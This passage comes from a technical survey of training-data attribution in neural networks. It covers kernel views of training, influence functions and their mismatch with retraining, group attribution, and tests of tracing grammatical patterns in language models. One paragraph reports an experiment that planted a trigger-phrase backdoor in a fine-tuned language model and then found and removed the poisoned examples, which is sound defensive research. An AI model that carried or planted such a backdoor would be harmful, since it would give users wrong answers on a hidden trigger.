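Under some conditions, training with a changing kernel can still produce a true kernel machine. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call the mechanism silent alignment. The kernel changes shape while the network's outputs are still close to zero, then grows only in scale as the network fits the data. Almost all of the change in the outputs therefore happens under one kernel, up to scale, as in the integral at the start of this section. Regression with the final kernel, rather than the initial one, therefore reproduces the trained network's predictions.

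They analyse this most fully in a linear network with two layers, f(x) = a · Wx, whose kernel is

K(x, x') = x^T W^T W x' + ‖a‖² x^T x'

When both layers start very small, the gradients are small too, so the loss hardly changes. But the rows of W still turn towards the direction β that determines the target. The kernel gains a term proportional to (β · x)(β · x'), which compares inputs only along β.

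With a learning rate of 1, a target of strength s and initial parameters of scale σ, alignment takes a time of about 1/s, and the loss starts to fall at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1, alignment takes a time of about 1, and the loss starts to fall at about 4.6 if σ is 0.1 and 9.2 if σ is 0.01, so the phases separate only slowly as the initial parameters shrink.

The analysis requires whitened data, meaning inputs transformed so that they vary equally in all directions. Experiments with nonlinear networks on whitened images agree with the analysis. For a ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, the kernel's alignment with the labels levelled off at a time of about 50, before the loss began to fall at about 300. The final kernel also predicted the outputs of a Wide-ResNet well, though that network was trained on only 100 images.

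Atanasov and colleagues found that silent alignment is weaker on data that isn't whitened, such as ordinary images. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the kernel changes shape while the loss is falling, and the network's predictions differ from those of regression with its final kernel. Silent alignment therefore justifies using the final kernel only under particular training conditions. Even then, the kernel depends on the training data, and removing an example could change the direction in which it aligns.

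### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features, so its kernel may have less reason to change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour by two conditions:

- Linearisation: each step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the change in the parameters.
- Fixed features: the gradient at each step is approximately the same as before fine-tuning.

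The one-step view needs only linearisation. Using one kernel for the whole run needs both conditions.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" studies masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, on 14 language tasks with small training sets. In standard fine-tuning, a new classifier replaces the model's output layer. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the task becomes a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, for example, one adds "This is" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

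The theory explains why the prompt matters. If pretraining has almost taught the model the task, its errors are small from the start, and a wide network can fit the new examples without changing its features much. A new, randomly initialised classifier makes large errors however good the pretrained model is. Consistent with this, the eNTK performed well in the experiments only with a meaningful prompt, and when it did, kernel dynamics could often describe the course of fine-tuning.

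This is better evidence of constancy than success with a final kernel, because the kernel at the start of fine-tuning contains nothing learned from the new examples. But it doesn't hold for every prompt and task, and the optimiser also limits it. Early in training, Adam's steps depend on the signs of the gradient's entries rather than their sizes. Malladi and colleagues therefore replace the training example's gradient with its signs:

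K_sign(x_q, x_i) = ∇f(x_q) · sign(∇f(x_i))

They cite a concurrent result that no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training, when batches are large.

For larger models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, report that the kernel's size changes but its direction stays nearly constant. They first released this work in November 2025. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of financial text, using low-rank adapters. The cosine between the current and initial kernel matrices stayed above 0.99. They call a kernel "NTK-like" if this cosine never falls below 1 − ε for some small ε, and prove that training then follows the initial kernel, with time rescaled, plus an error of at most

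η ‖K_0‖ ‖g‖ √(2ε)/(1 − ε)

where g contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

A cosine of 0.99 still allows changes in the kernel that matter. With ε = 0.01, the last factor in the bound is about 0.14. The bound limits the error relative to the largest change the initial kernel could produce, rather than the change it does produce. Late in training, the network's remaining errors often lie in directions where the kernel is weak, so the error allowed by the bound can be larger than the main term.

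The cosine can also be high because all the texts resemble one another. Suppose that before fine-tuning, each entry of the kernel matrix is 11 if two texts share a topic and 9 if they don't. After fine-tuning, it is 11 if they share a sentiment and 9 if they don't. If topic and sentiment are balanced and unrelated, the cosine between the two matrices is 100/101, or just over 0.99, although the kernel now separates texts by sentiment instead of topic. Subtracting the average similarity from each matrix before comparing them would reduce the cosine to 0.

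Wang and colleagues use the initial kernel to choose general training data for specialised tasks. Adding 9,000 selected examples to 1,000 from the target domain improved average scores by 8.7 points on Llama and 5.1 on Qwen, compared with less than one point from the domain examples alone. These gains don't show that the kernel stayed constant during training, because a kernel that ranks examples well at the start could produce them even if it changed afterwards.

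### Influence that changes from stage to stage

An example's influence can change even more than its similarity to the query. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to predict the properties of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved predictions for the sparrow while the network was learning the first distinction, but made them worse while it was learning the second.

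One method measures influence at a checkpoint by sampling many nearby parameter settings and computing the covariance between the losses on two examples. If the losses rise and fall together, giving one example more weight should lower the loss on the other. The method avoids inverting the Hessian and doesn't require training to have converged.

Their theory predicts a peak when the network moves from one kind of solution to another. If a share π of the sampled settings belongs to the new solution, the covariance gains a term

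π(1 − π) d_i d_j

where d_i is the difference in the average loss on example i between the two solutions. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition and 0.09 when π is 0.9. In the experiment, influence did peak as each new distinction emerged. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time, and removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when that period coincided with the peak.

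The same kinds of change appeared in the Pythia language models. Influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to grow after about 128 training steps, strengthened until around step 30,000, and then fell. This roughly matches the period in which Pythia models acquire the circuit for copying such patterns. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but soon hindered each other. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

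These results are evidence against giving each pair of examples one permanent influence score. Even if the kernel stays constant, influence can change sign. Suppose a network has three outputs, two for traits that all animals share and one that should be 1 for mammals and −1 for birds. The targets are (1, 1, 1) for the dog and (1, 1, −1) for the sparrow. If the kernel block between them is a positive multiple of the identity, a small training step on the dog helps the sparrow when the dot product of their errors is positive and hurts it when the product is negative. The outputs start at zero, so the errors initially equal the targets and their dot product is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Training on the dog therefore helps the sparrow at first. Once the network has learned the shared traits, the errors are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), their dot product is −1, and training on the dog hurts the sparrow.

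A sign change is therefore evidence that we must track the training errors over time, but only a direct measurement can show whether we must also track the kernel. Lee and colleagues also warn that positive and negative effects may cancel in methods that add up influence over a run. If the dog lowers the sparrow's loss by 1 early on and raises it by 0.8 later, the net reduction of 0.2 suggests a weak relationship. That may be right for the run as a whole, but it hides two large effects that a separate score for each stage would show.

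### Which assumption suits which training run

| Training run | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Very wide network, few examples, small learning rate | The initial kernel for the whole run |
| Very small initial parameters, whitened data | The final kernel for the whole run |
| Ordinary image classifier trained from scratch | Separate kernels for the early epochs; one kernel may be enough later |
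| Fine-tuning with a prompt that suits the task | Often the kernel at the start of fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with low-rank adapters | A nearly constant overall direction, but possible changes in small, important parts |
| Run in which a model passes through distinct stages | Separate influence scores for each stage |

For a new case, the most informative test is to compare the network with its own linearisation. Save the parameters at the start of the period in question, then train both the network and the model linearised at that point on the same batches with the same optimiser. For the queries of interest, compute

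r = ‖Δf − Δf_lin‖ / ‖Δf‖

where Δf and Δf_lin are the changes in their outputs over the period. If r is close to zero, one kernel is enough to describe how those predictions changed. If it is close to 1 or higher, the period needs to be divided into shorter ones, or the method has to follow every step. This test weights each part of the kernel by its effect on the predictions, which the cosine between two matrices doesn't do. It also avoids building the kernel matrix, because a forward-mode derivative gives the linearised output directly.

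A small r on the full training set doesn't guarantee accurate leave-one-out effects, because these are usually much smaller than the total change in a prediction. Checking them requires retraining both models without a group of examples and comparing how much each model's outputs change.

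## Are the methods answering the same question?

If we fit a linear model f(x) = wx to two identical training examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1, by minimizing half the summed squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 × w²/2, the weight is 2/2.1 and the model predicts 0.952 at x = 1. By the representer formula, each example contributes 0.476 to this prediction. But if we remove one example and refit, the weight becomes 1/1.1 and the prediction falls by only 0.043.

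Both figures are correct. The contributions divide up the prediction, so they must sum to 0.952. A removal effect also depends on which examples remain in the training set, and here an exact copy remains. The usual influence function wrongly estimates the removal effect as 0.023, and the leverage correction fixes this error. Attribution methods can therefore disagree because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different quantities. Better computation only resolves disagreements caused by inaccuracy.

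### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define an influence by three choices:

- The behaviour is the number measured on the query, such as its loss or a logit.
- The intervention is the change to the training data, such as removing an example or giving it more weight.
- The training process is what follows the intervention, such as one gradient step or retraining from scratch.

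The influence is the expected change in the behaviour. Typical choices for the methods covered so far are:

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step score | Query's loss or logit | Extra weight | One gradient step |
| TracIn | Query's loss | Extra weight | One-step effects added up over checkpoints |
| Influence function | Query's loss or logit | Tiny extra weight | Re-optimisation near the trained parameters |
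| Leave-one-out | Any | Removal | Retraining |

For a small extra weight on example i, many of these scores have the same form:

score = −s_q^T J_q R J_i^T g_i

The behaviour signal s_q is the derivative of the behaviour with respect to the query's logits, and the training signal g_i is the same loss derivative as in the one-step formula. The matrix R describes how training turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. It is ηI for the one-step score and the inverse Hessian for the influence function.

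In the model with two copies, s_q and both Jacobians are 1 and g_i is −0.048, so the score is 0.048 R. For one step, R is the step size η = 0.1, and the score is 0.0048. For the influence function, R is one over the Hessian, or 1/2.1, and the score is 0.023. If R is one over the penalty, or 10, the score is the contribution, 0.476. For a linear model fitted with this kind of penalty, contributions and one-step scores differ only by a constant factor, so they rank examples in the same order.

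### Exact scores that disagree

Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used logistic regression with a penalty, which has a single minimum that they could find to high precision. Changing one choice at a time, they compared how the resulting influences ranked 1,000 training examples:

| Choice changed | Comparison | Kendall's tau |
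|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query's loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query's loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Query's loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

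The soft margin is a monotonic function of the loss, so it gives the same ranking. The hard margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest other logit, depends on the probabilities differently. The intervention matters least. The rankings largely agree even with an extra weight of 0.1, which is like adding 2,000 copies of one image if the training loss is an average over the 20,000 examples.

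The near-zero agreement between one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings is the most important result because these are the scores of the first and third views. Poor convergence can't explain it in this model. The two scores had the same sign for only 52% of examples, about what chance would give. They agreed more on the highest-ranked examples: their top 5% overlapped by 38%, compared with 5% expected by chance. A short list of top examples may therefore look similar under both methods even though the full rankings are almost unrelated.

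Li and colleagues isolated approximation error by holding all three choices fixed. When the behaviour was the loss, the first-order formula ranked examples less accurately as the step size grew, but it stayed accurate for a logit, which is linear in this model's parameters.

### Choosing the behaviour in practice

The choice of behaviour also affects practical tasks. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then ranked the training images by their estimated harm to 5,000 correctly labelled ones. When they switched the behaviour from the loss to the correct class's logit, TracIn's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.349 to 0.602. The same switch lowered an inverse-Hessian method's score from 0.535 to 0.421, and that method did best with the hard margin, at 0.587. A last-layer tangent kernel used without the behaviour and training signals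 scored 0.197, almost the same as random ranking (0.198).

The effect was larger in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin detected the wrong answers well (0.64 to 0.94, where chance is 0.1), while scores based on the loss over the explanation were barely better than chance. For the mismatched explanations, a plain product of gradients scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

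They also planted a backdoor that made the model give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned examples with the answer logit as the behaviour, compared with 0.481 when the behaviour was the loss over the whole response. Removing the top tenth of the answer-logit ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% reached by removing all the poisoned examples. TRAK scored only 0.193 with the same answer logit, so choosing a suitable behaviour doesn't ensure that a method will find the poisoned examples.

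These results are good evidence against using the loss by default, but they don't provide a rule for choosing something better. Li and colleagues could identify the best behaviour because they knew which examples they had corrupted. In the wrong-label test, the best behaviour differed between the two methods. If the only problem were choosing the wrong behaviour, the same one should have been best for both, so errors specific to each method probably matter too.

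### Influence near the trained parameters

In Li and colleagues' check on a small convolutional network, the rankings from removal and from extra weight became almost unrelated, and their signs matched for only 5% to 11% of examples. A real difference between the interventions should not reverse nearly every sign. More likely, the network had not fully converged, so re-optimising it moved the query's loss in the same direction whatever the intervention. Reversing the sign for removal would then make the two signs disagree.

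Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examine this and other reasons why influence functions fail to match retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts:

1. Starting point: retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one near the trained parameters.
2. Damping: the damping constant holds the parameters close to their trained values.
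3. Non-convergence: retraining includes the effect of training for longer.
4. Linearisation: the influence function extends a slope in a straight line.
5. Solver error: practical methods only approximate the inverse-Hessian product.

Starting point, damping and non-convergence accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are a good approximation to something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

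(1/N) Σ_j D_j(θ, θ_s) − (1/N) ℓ_i(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here θ_s denotes the trained parameters, and D_j is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the output on example j has moved from the trained network's output. When the loss is half the squared error, D_j is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Minimising the objective worsens the fit to example i while limiting changes to the other predictions and to the parameters. Without the middle term, θ_s minimises the objective even if training stopped early.

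For instance, suppose the model f(x) = wx trains on ten copies of x = 1, y = 1 with no penalty, and stops early at w = 0.5. If we remove one copy and train to convergence, w rises to 1, as it would with all ten. The proximal objective (with λ = 0) and the influence function instead isolate the effect of removing one copy, and give w = 0.444 and w = 0.45 respectively.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives Spearman's rho between the influence estimates and three measured changes in test loss:

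| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero. Only two of the ten retraining correlations meet that threshold, and one of those is negative.

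This was a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu and colleagues. That paper found that the quality of the estimates depended strongly on the network's depth, width and weight decay, and on the choice of test point. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues agree that influence functions predict retraining poorly, but reject the label "fragile" because they estimate the proximal response accurately.

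The two sides' measurements are compatible, and which conclusion matters depends on what the user needs to know. An accurate estimate of the proximal response is little help to someone who needs to know what retraining would do. The proximal response shares the influence function's starting point and damping constant, so the two agree partly by construction. Agreement still isn't guaranteed, because the proximal response comes from optimising the full nonlinear network, and linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also adopted the proximal response as its target for language models.

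*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes another reference for people who have only the finished model, which is to train it further and measure how sensitive it is to each example. One-step methods sometimes approximated this sensitivity well, but their accuracy fell as the extra training went on. The accuracy of influence functions was steadier but, surprisingly, lower.

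### One run, an average or a distribution

Li and colleagues define influence as an expected change, which leaves open what to average over. Influence averaged over many seeds describes the training recipe, while influence measured with a fixed seed describes one run. MAGIC can predict small changes to such a run almost perfectly. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the whole distribution of outputs, rather than only its mean, with and without an example.

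Averaging over seeds can hide a training example's large effect. Suppose a network always outputs 0 on a query, but without a certain training example, it outputs 1 for half the seeds and −1 for the other half. The example's average effect is zero, even though it keeps the prediction the same across seeds. The Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions, which measures how far one has to move to become the other, is 1. In a small regression experiment, the example that changed the mean most was different from the one that changed the distribution most. Removing the one that changed the distribution most hardly moved the mean but made the predictions much more uncertain.

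The distributional approach can also justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. If training runs long enough with a shrinking learning rate and settles in a local minimum, under some further conditions the derivative through the training run converges to the influence function at that minimum, except for a component in flat directions. Shifting each of many trained networks by its own influence estimate then gives approximate samples of the networks that training without the example would produce. On the concrete data described earlier, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate reached about 0.9 late in training.

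This suggests another explanation for the fragility results, that leave-one-out comparisons fail mostly because of noise. Bae and colleagues compared single retrained networks, so averaging over seeds might have revealed some agreement. But the experiment that found agreement between averages used derivatives through the whole training run, so it supports influence functions only indirectly.

Averaging influence scores over seeds helped in a pruning experiment by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, who proposed the distributional approach. They removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions rated most harmful to an image transformer. Test accuracy improved more when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten seeds than by each seed's own scores, even though they retrained each network with its original seed. Influence functions evidently captured effects common to the seeds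 better than effects particular to each run.

### Adding up scores for a group

If we remove both copies from the ridge model, its prediction falls by the full 0.952. The two exact leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.087, and the two influence-function estimates add up to 0.045. A sum of individual scores near zero can also be misleading, because it may come from many weak examples or from strong ones that cancel out.

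Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. If u_i is the inverse Hessian of the average loss times example i's gradient, and u_S is the sum of these vectors over the group, then removing the group changes a target quantity F by about

(1/N) ∇F · u_S + (1/(2N²)) u_S^T H_F u_S

where H_F is the Hessian of the target. The added term is a sum over all pairs of examples in the group. When the target is a loss, a pair usually adds a positive amount if both examples shift the model in ways that affect the target similarly, and a negative amount if their shifts oppose each other.

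For six combinations of dataset and model, Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining. They used groups of similar examples, for which summing individual influence estimates is known to work badly. The correction gave the highest rank correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence functions.

They also used the correction to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Each choice took into account the examples already chosen, which discouraged near-copies. The average score over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest individual influence scores. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy was 46.8% with random selection, 19.4% with individual scores and 52.7% with the correction. Selecting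 texts that resembled the test problems did better than all three, at 58.4%.

But the correction changes nothing for the two copies in the ridge model, where the target is the prediction. The prediction is linear in w, so H_F is zero. The sum is wrong because each copy limits the effect of removing the other, and this limit disappears when both are removed. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the removed group's curvature. In the ridge model, this reduces the curvature from 2.1 to 0.1. Dividing the copies' combined error of 0.095 by 0.1 gives 0.952, the exact effect.

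For networks, Choi and colleagues divide the group into clusters with similar effects and fit a weight for each cluster. This predicted changes in the query's loss better than a plain sum did. But they measured the changes with the proximal response, whereas Heo and colleagues used retraining, so the two sets of gains are not comparable. Heo and colleagues also found that an older correction to the parameter shift was unstable in networks, so a method that is exact for ridge regression still needs testing against retraining.

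### Debugging, data removal and explanation

For debugging, the behaviour being traced should be as close as possible to the fault, such as the logit of the wrong answer. Leave-one-out effects are a poor guide if many similar examples cause the same fault. Summing one-step effects over training can give all of these examples high scores, and an engineer can then test them by removing them together. The type of intervention also matters. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a project that tried to reduce a language model's toxicity. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while penalising selected tokens during training reduced it at least fourfold.

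When someone withdraws data, the relevant effect is that of removing all their examples and retraining, averaged over seeds. In the ridge model, this effect would be 0.952 if one person owned both copies, but 0.043 for each owner if two people owned one each. Paying the two owners by their individual effects would leave more than 90% of the prediction unrewarded, so compensation needs a rule for sharing credit. The Shapley value gives each copy 0.476, the average of its effect when added first (0.909) and second (0.043).

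Explaining why one particular network made a prediction requires looking at its own training run rather than an average over seeds. Contributions along the training path account for how the prediction arose, and a derivative through the run estimates how it would have changed if the training data had been different. Neither shows what the model should train on next. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned it, and data that has contributed nothing so far may become useful later.

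## How much have these methods revealed about what networks learned?

Suppose a language model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", and an attribution method ranks a training sentence containing "himself" near the top. That result could support any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The sentence is relevant to the prediction.
2. Training without it, or without sentences like it, would weaken the preference.
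3. The model learned from it that a reflexive pronoun must match its subject.

Reading a training sentence is enough to judge its relevance, and retraining without it can test the effect of removing it. Neither shows which rule the model learned, since the model could assign a higher probability to "himself" only because that word often follows "boy".

The first evidence from large language models came in 2023, when Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions with EK-FAC and read the highest-scoring texts to see whether they were relevant. Much of the ranking depended on surface features, though the top texts for larger models shared fewer words with the query. Later tests on facts were discouraging. *Under the Influence* recounts that Ruis and colleagues (2025) found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases, and that Chang and colleagues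 (2025) found their own method, TrackStar, worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact. But a model may not have learned a fact from the texts that state it, so low retrieval could mean either that the method failed or that the test counted the wrong texts as correct.

### Retrieving sentences with a known property

*Under the Influence* deals with this problem by checking which training sentences the model learned a grammatical pattern from before testing attribution. For each of four patterns, the experimenters wrote a filter to find the training sentences that contain it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without the matching sentences, then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

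Each test item is a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The largest model had 356 million parameters and trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text.

For each pair, the experimenters scored a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the grammatical version minus their influence on the ungrammatical one, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. They compared three methods. GradSim is the cosine between projected gradients. TrackStar first rescales the gradients by their own second moments. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices and should come closest to the full influence function.

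| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | GradSim, top 10 | TrackStar, top 10 | K-FAC, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity ("not … anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question order ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

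K-FAC did best on all four patterns. The text describes GradSim as consistently the weakest, but TrackStar did much worse on question order. The number of pairs ranged from 33 for negative polarity to 354 for reflexives, and the results come from only one training seed.

Word matching would have found some of the same sentences. BM25, a word-matching method, scored 100% on reflexives and about as well as K-FAC on question order, but worse than the best attribution method on the other two patterns. Its perfect score on reflexives is nearly automatic, because subtracting the score for "herself" from the score for "himself" cancels the shared words, so the search returns sentences containing "himself". Among the sentences that K-FAC retrieved correctly, fewer than 3% of those for reflexives and question order used a different word from the query. For negative polarity about 30% did, such as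 "anymore" for a query with "at all", so there K-FAC found something more general than the word.

K-FAC passed a useful check by retrieving the pattern more often for pairs that the model learned from it. This held under nearly every definition of "learned" that the experimenters tried, but the gap was small for reflexives and question order. The small gap suggests that the scores for these patterns mostly follow the wording of the query, whether or not the model depends on the filtered sentences.

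Most of the top-ranked sentences that looked like misses because they lacked the full pattern still contained a partial cue. For "the boy hurt himself", for example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a masculine subject. Reading these sentences can't settle whether they helped the model.

Facts were harder to trace to training examples. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia passed the test for a fact if it ranked the right answer first in three differently worded templates. It passed for 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times. After the experimenters removed the sentences mentioning both entities, and for rarer entities those mentioning either one, it still passed for 17.3%. At best, 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both entities, or 35% for a model trained on the other corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia,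 66% mentioned only one, such as "Paris" without "France".

These figures probably understate how well the methods work. The scoring counted a sentence that mentioned one entity as a miss, even where the filter had removed such sentences as possible sources of the fact. Also, some of the 261 facts that the full model knew and the filtered model lost may never have depended on the filtered sentences, in which case no attribution method should have been expected to trace them there. The net loss was only about 100 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 160. The experimenters explain the gains by the removal of competing answers. For example, without "Warsaw" as a distractor, the model may correctly choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, so chance may have changed some answers in both directions.

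In a smaller comparison, the experimenters scored 16 pairs per pattern with several versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC. One version, which Grosse and colleagues used to process queries in batches, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Yet the share of its top ten that contained the pattern was never more than 6 percentage points below the best version's. Methods can therefore be about equally good at placing relevant sentences in the top ten while ranking most of the corpus differently.

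### Removing the influential sentences

Earlier work had shown that language models learn many grammatical patterns even after researchers filter out every direct example, so sentences without those patterns must help teach them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find such sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their initial parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used several hundred minimal pairs as queries and defined the margin m as the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The behaviour they attributed was the average of

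−log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. A pair's gradient weight is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.02 at m = 4. EK-FAC then ranked all the training sentences, with a correction to keep large gradients from dominating.

Dai and colleagues discarded the sentences that matched a filter for the pattern and called the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, its indirect evidence. They removed these sentences and retrained from the same initial parameters, with the same data order. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked closest to the vocabulary of the queries. The table gives accuracy on minimal pairs that played no part in choosing the sentences, averaged over the five models:

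| Grammatical / ungrammatical example | Full corpus | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this mouse / this mice | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| The dress crumples / The dresses crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| more than 5 forks / at least 5 forks (after "No man has revealed") | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| Only Bill would ever complain / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
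| It's herself who Karen criticized / It's herself who criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
| Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effects were also specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence reduced its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's. This is the best evidence so far that influence functions can find training text that a language model depends on, even when the text doesn't contain the pattern being tested.

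The evidence applies to groups of sentences, though, because no single sentence's score was tested. Dai and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. For two patterns, they also tried removing only the top 20,000 sentences, which caused about 60% as much damage as removing all 60,000. The order within the top group therefore contains some information, but less than it would if the highest-scoring sentences were far more important than the rest.

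General overlap in vocabulary can't explain the results, because removing the BM25 group usually did no more harm than removing random sentences. But BM25 searched for all the words in the queries, including names and nouns that have little to do with grammar. For the reflexive patterns, a sharper baseline would search only for words like "himself", which is effectively what the subtraction in *Under the Influence* does. A search for "themselves" would easily have found one of the influential sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Dai and colleagues also had no control group chosen by embedding similarity, which could pick up similar sentence structures without gradients.

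They did measure structure directly. Each filter consists of several conditions, such as "the reflexive's verb has a subject", and a sentence can meet some without meeting all. In the 11 patterns where this measure was informative, indirect evidence met the structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as random sentences, with a median of 4.7. Indirect evidence also overlapped more between related patterns, by an average of 11.7% for two patterns in the same grammatical category and 5.8% for two in different categories. Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 2.5%.

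Some of this indirect evidence is direct evidence that the filter missed. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun only because the filter's list of nouns doesn't include "products". Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand, so it is unclear how common such cases are. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, they found that removing indirect evidence did more damage than removing the same number of direct examples. But they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, so the comparison doesn't show that direct examples matter less.

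The largest effects are the hardest to explain as the loss of a grammatical rule. A model that has learned nothing about a pattern should choose correctly about half the time, unless something else about the sentences favours one version. After the removals, accuracy was below 50% on five of the 15 patterns and below 7% on two of them, where the models consistently chose the ungrammatical sentence. The removed sentences may have supported a preference for certain phrases that happened to give the right answer in these test items, and the opposite preference may have taken over without them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for patterns that the models hadn't learned well. The retraining shows that the removed sentences influenced the models' choices, but those choices may not have come from a grammatical rule.

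Testing the effect of removing the sentences took far more computing power than finding them. Training the 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on smaller L40S processors. Few groups could repeat the test for a model with billions of parameters.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) is more sceptical. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, summarise it as showing that large influence scores can correspond to negligible changes in a model's semantic behaviour. This is compatible with the grammar experiment, which removed thousands of sentences at once from the data used to train small models from scratch, and measured preferences between almost identical sentences. A high score on one text may mean little even when the top few percent of a ranking together have a large effect.

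### Attributing an internal concept

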